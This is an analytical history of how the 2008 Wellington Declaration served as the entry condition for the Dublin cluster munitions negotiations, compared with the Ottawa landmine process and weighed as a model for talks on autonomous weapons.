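# The Wellington Declaration of 2008 as a condition for joining the cluster munition treaty talks, and its use as a model for talks on autonomous weapons and AI

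## Before Wellington: why states left the UN talks and where the entry condition came from, 1996 to 2007

In February 2008, 82 states endorsed the Wellington Declaration, a one-page statement calling for a treaty against cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians. When formal negotiations opened in Dublin that May, only states that had endorsed the declaration could participate fully; others could attend as observers. People still cite this entry condition because it seems to offer a way around deadlock in arms talks. After nearly a decade of fruitless UN talks on autonomous weapons systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urged states to follow the same model.

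A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens to scatter many smaller explosives, or submunitions, over an area. Some of these fail to explode, and people go on dying from them after the fighting has stopped. In 2007 the charity Handicap International confirmed 13,306 casualties worldwide, about 98 percent of them civilians, and estimated the real total at 55,000 or more. Those figures appear in John Borrie's history of the treaty, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It is the fullest account of the talks, but not a detached one, because Borrie worked at the institute, advised several of the people involved and wanted the treaty to succeed.

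### The CCW and the failure of November 2006

The obvious forum for talks on cluster munitions was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva to discuss limits on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, which a UN legal opinion quoted by Human Rights Watch defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A decision can therefore pass without every state being in favour, but any one state can stop it by objecting.

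Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, traces the practice of deciding by consensus to the Cold War, when negotiators did not want to leave out any large ideological or regional bloc. One argument for consensus is that rules on a weapon do more good if the states that own it accept them, and the CCW's members included all the largest owners of cluster munitions. But a veto is much more useful to a government that wants nothing to happen than to one that wants a new treaty.

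In March 2006 Borrie told a meeting of officials and campaigners in London that he saw three possible outcomes for the CCW's Review Conference that November. The members might agree to negotiate serious restrictions, which he thought unlikely, or they might agree on nothing. He thought the worst outcome would be a mandate to keep talking, because the issue would stay in Geneva for years and anyone who started negotiations elsewhere would be accused of wrecking the CCW's work.

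War broke out in Lebanon in July 2006, and Israel used cluster munitions heavily in the war's last days in August. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's mine clearance centre in southern Lebanon, flew to Geneva and showed delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) pictures of unexploded submunitions in village centres, in trees and inside homes. Six states (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden) then proposed that the CCW negotiate a binding agreement. By the last day of the Review Conference, Sweden had gathered at least 25 states behind a call to ban cluster munitions that posed serious humanitarian hazards, for example because they were unreliable or inaccurate.

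The twenty-five supporting states were still less than a quarter of the membership, though under consensus their number hardly mattered. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed any mandate specific to cluster munitions. Britain worked out a text with them and with China, France, India and Pakistan, under which experts would meet once more to "consider further the application and implementation of existing international humanitarian law", with a particular focus on cluster munitions. Some supporting states had discussed over lunch whether to withhold their own consent until they got something better. Doing so would have left no mandate at all, which their opponents could have accepted. The conference adopted the British text. Mexico dissociated itself from the outcome, which was the one Borrie had called the worst.

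Norway had kept its name off the six-state proposal to avoid being locked into a CCW process. On the second-to-last day, its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would hold a conference in Oslo to start work on a ban. The head of the US delegation said he was disappointed and that going outside the CCW would weaken the law of war. The British, who had spent five days assembling their compromise, felt that Norway had suddenly undermined them.

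### The landmine model

Norway was following a precedent. On 3 May 1996, an earlier CCW Review Conference ended with new restrictions on anti-personnel landmines but no ban, although more than 40 states already wanted one. Canada then invited supporters of a ban to meet in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October. According to Human Rights Watch, the organisers limited participation to states that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. Fifty states took part on those terms, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* counts another 24 as observers.

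The condition was mild, since the final declaration committed participants to work for the "earliest possible conclusion" of a binding ban but named no date. Moher (1996) sent the declaration to the UN in *Letter dated 16 October 1996 from the Representative and Ambassador of Canada*. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, set a date in his closing speech, when he invited governments to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were both on the Red Cross delegation to the treaty negotiations, recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that this surprised the governments in the room. States that had come to Ottawa to support a general aim now faced a fourteen-month deadline, in what soon became known as the Ottawa Process.

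Austria drafted a treaty and revised it twice. In June 1997, 156 states met in Brussels to prepare for the final negotiations, due to open in Oslo on 1 September. Borrie, on the blog Disarmament Insight in February 2008, described the Brussels outcome as a package of a text, a set of voting rules and a declaration.

The text was Austria's third draft. It served as the basic proposal, the draft that a conference starts from and that states propose amendments to. It already contained a near-total ban, so a state that wanted an exception had to persuade others to add one.

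Norway, as host, announced the voting rules at the end of the Brussels meeting. It modelled them on the rules used to negotiate the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions. If states could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority would decide. This was a large change for diplomats used to Geneva, but it had precedents. At Brussels the Red Cross called the new process a return to older practice, and ICRC's *International Conference for the Total Prohibition of Anti-personnel Mines* (1997) points out that the negotiators of the 1949 Geneva Conventions had not needed consensus either.

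The Brussels Declaration, which Borrie called the "ticket to ride", determined which states could vote in Oslo. Only those that had formally supported it counted as participants. Maslen and Herby record that all other states present were observers, with the same status as the UN and the Red Cross.

He also wrote that subscribing states in effect accepted the draft and the voting rules, but the declaration's wording is looser than that. It takes up barely a page of the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 9 July 1997 addressed to the Secretariat of the Conference* (1997). Its signatories affirm that a treaty should include a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stockpiled and removed mines, and help with clearance, and they set the end of 1997 as their deadline. They forward the Austrian draft to Oslo for consideration "together with other relevant proposals which may be put forward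 there", and they do not mention voting. Apart from the word "comprehensive", nothing in the declaration stopped a government from signing it and then proposing amendments in Oslo.

The organisers also left the list of subscribing states open after June. Ninety-seven states had joined by the end of the Brussels meeting, far more than the 45 the organisers had thought necessary for credibility. The United States, Japan, Australia and Poland were not among them, but *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a report on the Oslo negotiations, lists all four as full participants. If the organisers applied their own rule, these states must have subscribed over the summer.

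### The United States in Oslo, September 1997

The US government announced on 18 August that it would participate fully, but made clear it would sign only if the other states changed the draft. Accounts of its demands differ slightly. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* lists three at the outset: an exception for the Korean Peninsula, a narrower definition of an anti-personnel mine, and stronger transparency measures. Rutherford describes a take-it-or-leave-it package of five demands, adding a delay before the treaty took effect and a right to withdraw in a national emergency.

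In the dispute over the definition, a small amendment would have kept three American weapons legal. The draft allowed anti-tank mines to carry "anti-handling devices", which go off when someone tampers with the mine. The United States wanted this to cover devices placed near the mine as well as those attached to it. The three weapons combined anti-tank mines with anti-personnel mines, and the anti-personnel mines would then have counted as anti-handling devices. One negotiator told Velin that this amounted to relabelling the anti-personnel mines.

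Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the US delegation's demands, and Japan also wanted states to be able to defer their obligations. The African states, many of which had mines in their own soil, opposed them. They made up about a third of the participants, enough to keep any concession from reaching a two-thirds majority. The Americans dropped their demand for a Korean exception and asked for a nine-year deferral of certain provisions, which would have allowed them to keep mines in Korea. When the others refused that too, the United States withdrew on the last working day. According to Velin, it preferred this to forcing a vote it knew it would lose. The conference accepted the treaty on 18 September without the American exceptions, and more than 120 states signed it in December, but the United States did not.

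The declaration therefore did not keep out the United States, the most powerful state that wanted a weaker treaty. The American delegation pressed for exceptions for more than two weeks and left when it chose to. A strict basic proposal and a two-thirds rule together defeated its amendments. The chairman never called a vote, but Rutherford argues that the possibility of one deterred weakening amendments, because a delegation had to know it had the support of many others before it proposed anything. This argument cannot be tested by rerunning the conference under consensus, but the way the United States left fits it well.

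Participant status was a poor guide to what a government would accept, and not only for the United States. Venezuela had joined the declaration in June but still wanted to reserve the right to use mines in "exceptional situations". Writing as the conference closed, Velin listed it with Japan and Spain among the full participants that might not sign. A delegate from an observer state, by contrast, said his country was very close to signing.

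The entry condition may still have mattered by making it harder for opponents to block the treaty's final adoption. Velin counted 90 participants and 32 observers. With 90 states voting, it would have taken 31 to deny the treaty its two-thirds majority. Had all 122 states had a vote, it would have taken 41, so the observers would have needed only nine allies among the participants if they had all voted against. That is an extreme case, since some observers were friendly. The condition seems better suited to protecting the treaty's adoption from declared opponents than to protecting its text from half-hearted supporters. Stopping an amendment takes only a third of the votes, and supporters of a ban would have had those whether or not the observers could vote.

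### Oslo again, and the road to Wellington

Norway controlled entry to the cluster munitions conference of 22 and 23 February 2007 by invitation. It first invited the states that had backed Sweden's call in Geneva, and hoped about 30 would come. Forty-nine came, including Japan and Poland, which had defended their stocks of the weapon in the CCW and insisted on attending. The United States did not attend, and apparently had not received a formal invitation. Norway did want Britain there, although Britain had brokered the weak mandate in Geneva, because its presence would reassure other NATO members. Støre said that "having the UK on the inside" made it harder to call the project hostile to the alliance.

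Norwegian and Mexican diplomats had trimmed the draft declaration in the hope that "it would be impossible for many countries not to support it". In the final version, states committed themselves to conclude by 2008 a binding treaty prohibiting "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and to provide for survivors, clearance and the destruction of stockpiles. Norway's negotiators deliberately left "unacceptable harm" undefined, so a government could read the phrase as covering every cluster munition or only the oldest and least reliable ones. British officials noticed that the invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, and that the draft omitted the word "those".

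Forty-six of the 49 states endorsed the Oslo Declaration; Japan, Poland and Romania did not. Japan still attended the later conferences, so Human Rights Watch overstates the case when it writes that the organisers required states to endorse a declaration at the first meeting. During 2007 the series of conferences, which became known as the Oslo Process, had a shared aim and a deadline but no entry condition.

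Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru ran the process as its Core Group. They prepared the meetings and drafts and helped one another keep the process moving, but did not take a common position on definitions or other matters of substance. Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland had helped at the start but gradually stopped. The Swedish and Swiss governments appeared determined to keep their cluster munitions.

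Attendance grew from 68 states in Lima in May to 138 in Vienna in December, and many of the newcomers were developing countries more interested in the victims than in the weapon's military uses. For Vienna, the Core Group circulated a draft that banned all cluster munitions and left three blank lines for exceptions, so anyone who wanted to keep a type had to argue for it. Arguing for an exception became harder during the conference, when Norwegian researchers and a British bomb disposal expert presented a study of the M-85, a self-destructing Israeli submunition that several governments regarded as the safe kind. UNIDIR's history puts its failure rate in Lebanon at about 10 percent, ten times the 1 percent standard that defenders of such weapons relied on.

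These developments alarmed the Like-minded, a loose group of about 15 states, mostly US allies. Britain, France, Germany and Denmark were among the most active, and all four had endorsed the Oslo Declaration. The group had an alternative forum in the CCW, whose members had finally agreed in November to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. At the end of the Vienna meeting, the group resolved to use the next conference, in Wellington, to force a negotiation on the definition of the banned weapons, transition periods during which states could keep using them, and interoperability, meaning joint military operations with allies that stayed outside the treaty.

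## Wellington, February 2008: what states endorsed and what it admitted them to

The Like-minded did not get that negotiation at the conference, which New Zealand hosted from 18 to 22 February 2008. On the last day, they all endorsed a declaration that sent the draft treaty to Dublin without any of their changes. They could endorse it because it committed them to very little, and endorsing it gave them a vote in Dublin.

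### The text of the Declaration

The Wellington Conference on Cluster Munitions (2008) issued the Declaration with a list of the states subscribing to it. The Declaration opens by repeating the aim set in Oslo and names two "essential elements" of the treaty: a ban on using, producing, transferring and stockpiling the weapons, and a framework for cooperation and assistance that includes teaching people to avoid unexploded weapons. Both come almost unchanged from the Oslo Declaration, as a comparison of the two texts in The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* shows.

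The subscribing states thank the UN, the Red Cross and campaigners, and welcome Ireland's plan to open a conference in Dublin on 19 May to "negotiate and adopt" the treaty. They decide to forward the draft convention of 21 January to the conference as the basic proposal, along with "other relevant proposals", meaning those in a compendium attached to the Declaration and any that states might put forward in Dublin. They affirm their objective of finishing the negotiations in May and invite all other states to join them.

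The Declaration is a political statement and is not legally binding. It has no ratification procedure and no penalty for a government that changes its mind. Its language is in one respect milder than Oslo's, since it affirms the objective of concluding a treaty where states in Oslo had committed themselves to conclude one. Human Rights Watch (2008), which campaigned for the treaty, announced that the Declaration "commits states to participate in the formal negotiations in Dublin", but the text contains no such promise. Kuwait endorsed it in Wellington but is listed as an observer in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008).

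The Declaration also left open which weapons the treaty would ban, since it kept Oslo's undefined phrase "unacceptable harm". The draft convention was much stricter and left room for hardly any exceptions. As Borrie points out in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008), the Core Group had already left the phrase out of the definition in its text for Vienna, and by the end of that conference only one of the three blank lines for exclusions was still open. A state that endorsed the Declaration therefore accepted this draft as the starting text, along with an aim loose enough to allow almost any exception. It did not have to accept the draft as it stood, and Britain endorsed the Declaration even though it told the closing session that it could not yet support the draft "in its entirety".

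### Rule 1

The entry condition is in Rule 1 of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008), not in the Declaration itself. The draft is dated 21 February, and delegates received it the day before the Wellington conference ended. Under Rule 1, states that had subscribed to the Declaration "on that date or subsequently" would be invited to participate. Other states could attend only as observers, and only if the Irish government invited them.

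The word "subsequently" made the condition easy to meet. The rule set no deadline, and a state did not need to have attended Wellington or any earlier conference. The Cluster Munition Coalition, in *States endorsing Wellington Declaration* (2008), explained that a government could endorse late by emailing or faxing the conference secretariat, or by contacting New Zealand's missions to the UN. The rules included no test of a government's sincerity. Rules 5 and 6 allowed objections to a delegation's participation, but the delegation kept its full rights until the conference had ruled on the objection.

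A government that did not subscribe to the Declaration had a weaker claim to a seat than the campaigners did, because it needed an invitation from Ireland. Rule 1 admitted the UN, the Red Cross and the Cluster Munition Coalition, an international alliance of groups working for a ban, as observers without one.

A state that had not subscribed to the Declaration also had no say in adopting Rule 1, which excluded it. Under Rule 19, the draft rules applied provisionally until the conference adopted them, so only subscribers could vote on Rule 1. They adopted the rules on the first morning in Dublin, and the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Opening Ceremony and First Session of the Plenary* (2008) records no objection.

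Governments knew in Wellington what endorsement was for. Phil Goff, New Zealand's disarmament minister, had explained before the conference that states would subscribe to a declaration before formally negotiating in Dublin, according to Scoop's *Wellington conference to bring cluster munitions solution a step closer*. UNIDIR's history goes further and treats endorsement as acceptance of the rules of procedure. The Declaration does not mention the rules, and neither did the Brussels Declaration in the landmine talks. But governments that endorsed the Declaration on the Friday had received the rules on the Thursday, so they would have had difficulty claiming later that the rules surprised them.

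### The dispute over the draft

The Like-minded tried to get their exceptions into the draft in Wellington rather than wait to propose amendments in Dublin, where changing the basic proposal might take a two-thirds majority, as in the landmine talks. If the draft already contained the exceptions, their opponents would need that majority to remove them.

Human Rights Watch objected most to the exceptions proposed by France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. It reported that Germany and Japan, with British support, asked for a transition period, and that Canada, Germany and Japan, with Australian support, wanted to delete or weaken the ban on assisting other states' use of the weapons. Some proposals fitted a single weapon fairly closely. Britain suggested excluding "direct fire" munitions, which would have protected its M-73, a submunition carried by a rocket, on the grounds that the rocket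 flew flat instead of in an arc.

The argument about interoperability had more substance. The draft treaty prohibited helping anyone do what it banned. Australia and eleven other states argued in a paper that this rule could expose their personnel to prosecution for ordinary work alongside an ally. A soldier who calls for air support does not choose the bomb, and an officer in a coalition headquarters cannot leave the room whenever cluster munitions come up. The landmine treaty contained a similar rule, but allies were much less likely to use mines. Norway, a NATO member, replied that armies bound by different treaties already solved such problems in practice. The United States was not in Wellington, but according to UNIDIR's history, its embassies had circulated a paper to NATO governments in late 2007 that made almost the same points as Australia's.

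On Wednesday morning France, supported by Britain and the Netherlands, demanded that any revised draft include their proposals. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador chairing the conference, refused because none of the proposals commanded agreement. Disarmament Insight reported that night that they had replied, fairly, that the existing text did not command agreement either. In most treaty talks, disputed wording stays in square brackets until states agree on it. In the Oslo Process, the chairs wrote each draft themselves, based on where they thought the balance of opinion lay. Governments that disagreed had few grounds for challenging the chairs' judgement, and the Like-minded complained that the process was opaque.

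British diplomats called their approach "shock and recover", by which they meant creating a sense of crisis to bring the organisers round to their view. Later that morning a meeting between the Like-minded and the Core Group turned into an angry exchange, with MacKay as the main target. The exchange seems to have made the Core Group more determined. Some of the Like-minded were by then threatening to leave the Oslo Process.

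The Core Group held that states should discuss the draft in Wellington and negotiate it in Dublin. Its members also thought the draft had more legitimacy than the proposals, because it had come out of several rounds of open talks, while many of the proposals were plainly minority views. Some members privately feared that accepting a few governments' wording on disputed points would oblige them to accept everyone's. They also had to consider the supporting states. A Lebanese delegate, Ahmad Arafa, had organised a group called the Friends of the Affected, using a leaked campaigners' list of every government's position. On Thursday afternoon a delegation speaking for about 30 developing and affected countries asked MacKay not to give way.

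In an interview for UNIDIR's history, MacKay recalled that he had been prepared to offer the Like-minded placeholder wording on interoperability and a broader version of the remaining exclusion, as long as the exclusion did not name specific weapons. He thought the talks had come "quite close" to this. By Thursday, though, either camp would have taken any revision as a defeat.

Over lunch that day, some of the Like-minded indicated that they could accept a compendium of national proposals attached to the Declaration. The Core Group agreed that evening and left the draft unchanged. The compendium contained wording from 20 countries. Most of it came from the Like-minded, but Indonesia, Lesotho, Mozambique and Peru also contributed. The conference had made useful progress on clearance and assistance to victims, but the Core Group could not update some articles and not others, so Austria and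 Ireland had to put their work on these subjects in the compendium too.

The entry condition gave both camps leverage. A government that refused to endorse the declaration would lose its vote in Dublin, which is presumably one reason the Like-minded did not carry out their threat. But because every government had to endorse at the end of the week to qualify, the Like-minded could also refuse together, and the Core Group needed them. As late as Thursday night, MacKay and his colleagues did not know whether many of the Like-minded would endorse. If the organisers had invited everyone to Dublin without conditions, as they had to Wellington, the Like-minded would have had less to bargain with and might not have obtained even the compendium.

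### Fifteen endorsements with a caveat

The two camps disagreed about what the compromise meant. Some of the Like-minded had wanted the Declaration to give the compendium the same status as the draft, but the Core Group refused again on Friday morning. In the closing session, 72 states spoke in favour of the Declaration. According to Disarmament Insight's *From Welly to Dublin* (2008), fifteen of them did so on the understanding that the two texts would have equal status in Dublin: Australia, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Switzerland. Seven of these had backed Sweden's call for a ban in Geneva in November 2006.

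Their understanding is hard to reconcile with the rules. Rule 30 makes the draft of 21 January "the basic proposal for consideration by the Conference". Rule 31 covers "other proposals", which delegations should normally submit in writing in time for circulation the day before. (Borrie's blog calls these rules 31 and 32, but they are 30 and 31 in both the draft of 21 February and the version adopted in Dublin.) Borrie, who added that he was not a lawyer, took this to mean that a "firewall" protected the draft but not the compendium. Even under the written rules, that protection was incomplete, because Rule 53 allowed committees to decide by simple majority before a text went back to the full conference.

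MacKay and Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, the Irish ambassador who was to preside in Dublin, both explained from the podium that the draft came under Rule 30 and the compendium under Rule 31. But O'Ceallaigh kept telling delegations that "for all effective purposes" there was no difference between the two rules. That would be true as long as nobody called a vote. MacKay thought the question irrelevant, since "either we'll get a deal in Dublin or we won't".

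The caveats had no visible legal effect. Rule 1 required subscription and made no provision for conditional subscription, and the official list includes all fifteen states without any note. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of First Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) shows that delegates went through the draft article by article and considered the proposals from Wellington, and later ones, alongside it. The conference's list of documents has 47 papers from states before the adopted agenda, twelve of them from Britain. Borrie reports that the status of the compendium never became an issue.

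Some of the resentment in the closing session was about the campaigners. During the week a few of them, including survivors, had stood outside the town hall with placards, one of which read "Shame on you!" and named Britain, France, Japan, Germany and Denmark. Delegates also complained about clapping and filming inside, and alleged that there had been heckling. Canada, which had worked closely with campaigners on the landmine treaty, protested that they had vilified it, and it denied covering for the United States. The placards were not part of the Cluster Munition Coalition's plan, and they probably achieved less than its weapons experts did. The experts took part in the consultations upstairs and questioned each proposed exception in detail, so effectively that some of the Like-minded afterwards asked Ireland to keep campaigners out of informal consultations in Dublin.

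### How many states subscribed

The official list has 82 states, including Iceland, which sent its endorsement by fax. That is ten more than spoke in the closing session, so others presumably notified the secretariat in writing too. By 26 February, Serbia, Fiji, and Bosnia and Herzegovina had brought the total to 85, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition.

The number of states that had endorsed the Declaration by the time of the Dublin conference is less certain. UNIDIR's history gives 111 before the conference opened on 19 May. Borrie's 2008 article gives 119 by 23 May, the end of the first week, citing a list from New Zealand's foreign ministry. Both figures can be right if eight states subscribed that week, which Rule 1 allowed. But 111 was also the first count of delegations taking part in Dublin, later corrected to 107. The figure in UNIDIR's history may be that count, used by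 mistake, so 119 is safer.

Accounts of attendance in Wellington also differ. Goff (2008), in *More than 80 countries sign up*, put it at 103 countries, while Borrie's blog gave 122 states and his later article 124. The figure of 124 comes from a press release issued the day before the conference opened. According to UNIDIR's history, 122 governments registered, so probably about 20 of them did not attend. If so, the number endorsing the declaration on the last day was about four-fifths of the number attending.

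Israel, Russia and the United States stayed away from Wellington, so the conference could not show whether they would endorse the Declaration to join the treaty talks. Among the states that attended, the condition did little to separate opponents of the draft from supporters. On the last day, Thompson named nine states at the conference that opposed the current wording, in *Activists Sense Victory For Cluster Bomb Ban As Wellington Conference Nears End*. All of them except Turkey endorsed the Declaration.

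## Dublin, May 2008, and after: who took part and how much the condition explains

Negotiations opened on 19 May 2008 at Croke Park in Dublin. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* lists 107 participating states, which could vote, and 20 observers. The participants included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia and the nine other states that had endorsed the Wellington Declaration with a caveat. Another 34 participants came from Africa. The observers included four NATO members with sizeable armies (Greece, Poland, Romania and Turkey), as well as Colombia, Egypt, Iraq, Singapore, Thailand and Ukraine.

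Six of the 82 states on the Wellington list did not use the vote it gave them in Dublin. Kuwait came as an observer, and Algeria, Angola, the Marshall Islands, Nepal and Niue are not listed as either participants or observers. That leaves 76, so at least 31 of the 107 participants must have subscribed to the Declaration after the Wellington conference. Campaigners in dozens of countries had spent the spring asking governments to subscribe, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's history of the treaty for UNIDIR. The Declaration gave them a small, definite request to make, which may have been one of the condition's more useful effects.

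The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Korea are on neither list. Any of them could have had a vote by subscribing to a declaration that did not bind them to the draft. The condition probably had little to do with their absence, since Israel, Russia and the United States had also stayed away from Wellington, where no condition applied. On 21 May Stephen Mull, a senior State Department official, explained at a press briefing in Washington why the United States had refused to attend. He focused on the damage he expected the treaty to do to joint operations with allies. Still, the Americans had joined the landmine talks only when formal negotiations began, so they might have come to Dublin if there had been no condition.

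### The voting rules

Rule 36 required participants to try for general agreement first. If that failed, the president was to consult his eight vice-presidents and recommend what to do next, which could mean a vote. Rule 37 gave each participating state one vote. Rule 38 required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance and a simple majority on procedure, not counting abstentions. Under Rule 53, a simple majority was enough in committee, including the Committee of the Whole, where all the delegations worked through the draft. The full conference then had to adopt the result.

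With all 107 participants voting, 72 votes could adopt the treaty and 36 could block it. To see how much the entry condition mattered, suppose that Ireland had given everyone a vote, and that the 20 observers, the eight absent powers and the 15 states with caveats had voted against the treaty while everyone else voted for it.

| Who votes | Votes needed | For | Against | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
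| The 107 participants | 72 | 92 | 15 | 20 |
| Participants and 20 observers | 85 | 92 | 35 | 7 |
| Participants, observers and eight absent powers | 90 | 92 | 43 | 2 |

The treaty passes even in the last case, because under the two-thirds rule no state could have vetoed it, even if Russia and the United States had taken part.

Two votes is a thin margin, though. Estonia, Spain and Sweden, which are not among the fifteen, all had doubts about the treaty or weapons to lose under it. If they had also voted no, the result would have been 89 to 46 and the treaty would have failed. With only the 107 voting, the same three defections would not have changed the outcome. The example overstates the opposition, because several observers were friendly to the treaty and at least some of the fifteen wanted to join it. But it shows that the condition helped protect the treaty against the risk of a large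 coalition of opponents.

As in the landmine talks, the condition did less to protect the text from weakening amendments. Even with 135 states voting, the 43 imagined opponents would have been 25 votes short of a simple majority in committee. The African states that took part were, on their own, only two votes short of being able to block any proposal in the full conference, and nearly all of them opposed exceptions.

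Nobody called a vote on the treaty, but the possibility of one affected how the conference ran. At the opening session its president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, said he hoped for consensus and then told delegates, "we will adopt a Convention by the end of next week". He could promise this only because adoption did not require every state's consent.

Delegations could also see how many others opposed a proposal. On the first Friday O'Ceallaigh raised the proposals by Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland for a transition period. Switzerland asked to postpone the subject until Tuesday, when the definition would be clearer, and Britain, Denmark, Japan and Slovakia agreed. Mexico suggested that everyone give their views straight away, and nearly 60 delegations, more than half the participants, then spoke against any transition period. This effectively ended the idea, although Germany spent the weekend consulting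 on it.

### What the condition added

Since the voting rules would have applied anyway, the case for the condition has to rest on what else it contributed. It gave the participants a shared starting text and a target date, because all of them had endorsed the Declaration. O'Ceallaigh made use of this. The summary record for 28 May on the website of the Convention on Cluster Munitions shows him reminding delegates, as he asked them to accept the final text, that they had all endorsed the Oslo and Wellington Declarations and committed themselves to concluding a treaty that year. (This was a little generous, since Japan had declined to endorse the Oslo text.)

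The condition also reduced the scope for obstruction. Any participant, but no observer, could move to adjourn a meeting or appeal against a ruling by the chair, and the conference then had to vote at once. After allowing for translation and legal checks, the Irish had eight or nine working days, and they had to leave the stadium by Friday lunchtime because Céline Dion was singing there that evening. A few delegations could have used up much of that time with such motions, even if they lost every vote.

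Finally, the condition may have made general agreement possible. Had Russia or the United States taken part and held to its position, the conference would have had to weaken the treaty or vote on it. In a vote, Britain, Japan and other American allies might have had to oppose Washington in public. UNIDIR's history shows how anxious several of them were about doing so, and some might well have abstained or left.

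All this depends on the great powers wanting to attend. If they would have stayed away anyway, the condition had a real but modest effect, because it denied a vote to at most nineteen states (the observers other than Kuwait), and even they could have subscribed to the Declaration on the day.

### What the treaty banned

The Convention bans the use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, with extensions possible. They must also provide care and support for victims on their territory. States cannot join with reservations. The Oslo phrase "unacceptable harm" remains only in the preamble.

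Most of the first week's argument was about the definition in Article 2. Don MacKay, who had chaired the Wellington conference, ran these talks in open meetings where campaigners and the Red Cross could speak. When a government proposed an exception, he asked what the weapon did to civilians and often called on Colin King, a former British army bomb disposal expert, to assess the answer. He also asked states that wanted no exceptions what harm a particular weapon had caused. Those states stayed in the talks, although they found it awkward to negotiate the wording of an exclusion they opposed in principle.

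The resulting exclusion covers only weapons that meet five criteria. The weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each of these must weigh more than 4 kilograms, be designed to find and attack a single target, destroy itself electronically if it fails, and have a separate electronic feature that makes it inert. Because a weapon must meet all five, the M-85 did not qualify despite its self-destruct mechanism, and neither did Britain's M-73 or cluster munitions made in Spain and Sweden.

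Two European artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, fell outside the treaty's definition of a cluster munition. Each carries two submunitions that search for a vehicle. The definition also covered only submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms, which excluded the heavier ones in APACHE, a French runway-attack weapon. MacKay's first text left out this weight limit, and Norway reintroduced it in the second week with an explanation that satisfied the other delegations.

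The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, made by the American company Textron, worked on similar principles to the European shells. Textron argued that it too avoided the dangers of ordinary cluster munitions, but the treaty banned it because it carried too many submunitions and they were too light. The United States had no delegation in Dublin to argue for different limits, and this was perhaps the clearest disadvantage of its absence.

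Domestic politics explains better than the entry condition why Britain gave up the M-85, which its defence minister was still defending in January. In a poll commissioned by campaigners, nearly 80 percent of respondents wanted Britain to support a ban, and on the opening day *The Times* printed a letter from retired generals urging the government to give up its remaining stocks. On 21 May Gordon Brown, the prime minister, told British negotiators to "work intensively" for a ban, and a week later he accepted one that covered every cluster munition in British service. Borrie thinks the government had effectively made its choice by the middle of the first week. France had reviewed its arsenal before Wellington and concluded that most of its cluster munitions were of limited use.

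### Article 21 and the absent United States

The condition kept the United States from voting, but American concerns still made it into the text. In April Richard Kidd, a State Department official, had warned publicly that "cooperation within NATO is in the crosshairs of the Oslo treaty". Mull claimed in May that the draft would in effect stop American warships from joining relief operations alongside members of the treaty, because most American units carried cluster munitions. American diplomats had been telling allies much the same in private for months. Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy and Japan raised interoperability in Dublin, partly for Washington's reasons and partly because their own soldiers would have faced prosecution.

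Norway wanted to lead these consultations, but the Like-minded distrusted it on the subject, so O'Ceallaigh asked a Swiss diplomat, Christine Schraner Burgener, to lead them. Switzerland belonged to the Like-minded but, as a neutral state, had less at stake in joint operations. Unlike MacKay, she worked mainly with a small group, at first about fifteen delegations. Military lawyers from Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan dominated the discussion. By the middle of the first week they had agreed to leave Article 1's ban on assistance unchanged and put their exception in a separate article.

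Article 21 overrides Article 1 to let members and their personnel take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. A member still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly ask for their use where it alone controls the choice of munitions. It must also tell its partners about its obligations and do its best to discourage them from using the weapons. An officer who calls for air support without choosing the bomb therefore runs much less legal risk than under the Wellington draft.

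Britain also asked for wording that would let members host foreign forces engaged in banned activities, because the United States probably kept cluster munitions at bases on British territory. Many delegations saw this as a loophole for the United States, and Schraner left it out of her final proposal. Britain dropped the demand late on the last Tuesday. The next afternoon, three campaigners urged O'Ceallaigh to limit the exception to the ban on assistance. The Canadian head of delegation called the existing text a red line, and O'Ceallaigh refused to reopen it. He had just come from difficult meetings with the African and Latin American groups, and was not sure he had persuaded either to accept the package.

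The Cluster Munition Coalition called Article 21 the "only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text". Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, one of the three campaigners, thought it would make no humanitarian difference, because he did not expect any member to knowingly help the United States use cluster munitions. Either way, the article shows that even when an entry condition keeps a government out of the talks, its allies will still raise its concerns there if they share them.

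The supporting states accepted the exception because they preferred general agreement, though they might have had the votes to reject it. The Irish believed that losing Britain would make it harder for other American allies with stockpiles to join, and those allies had made such an exception a condition of joining.

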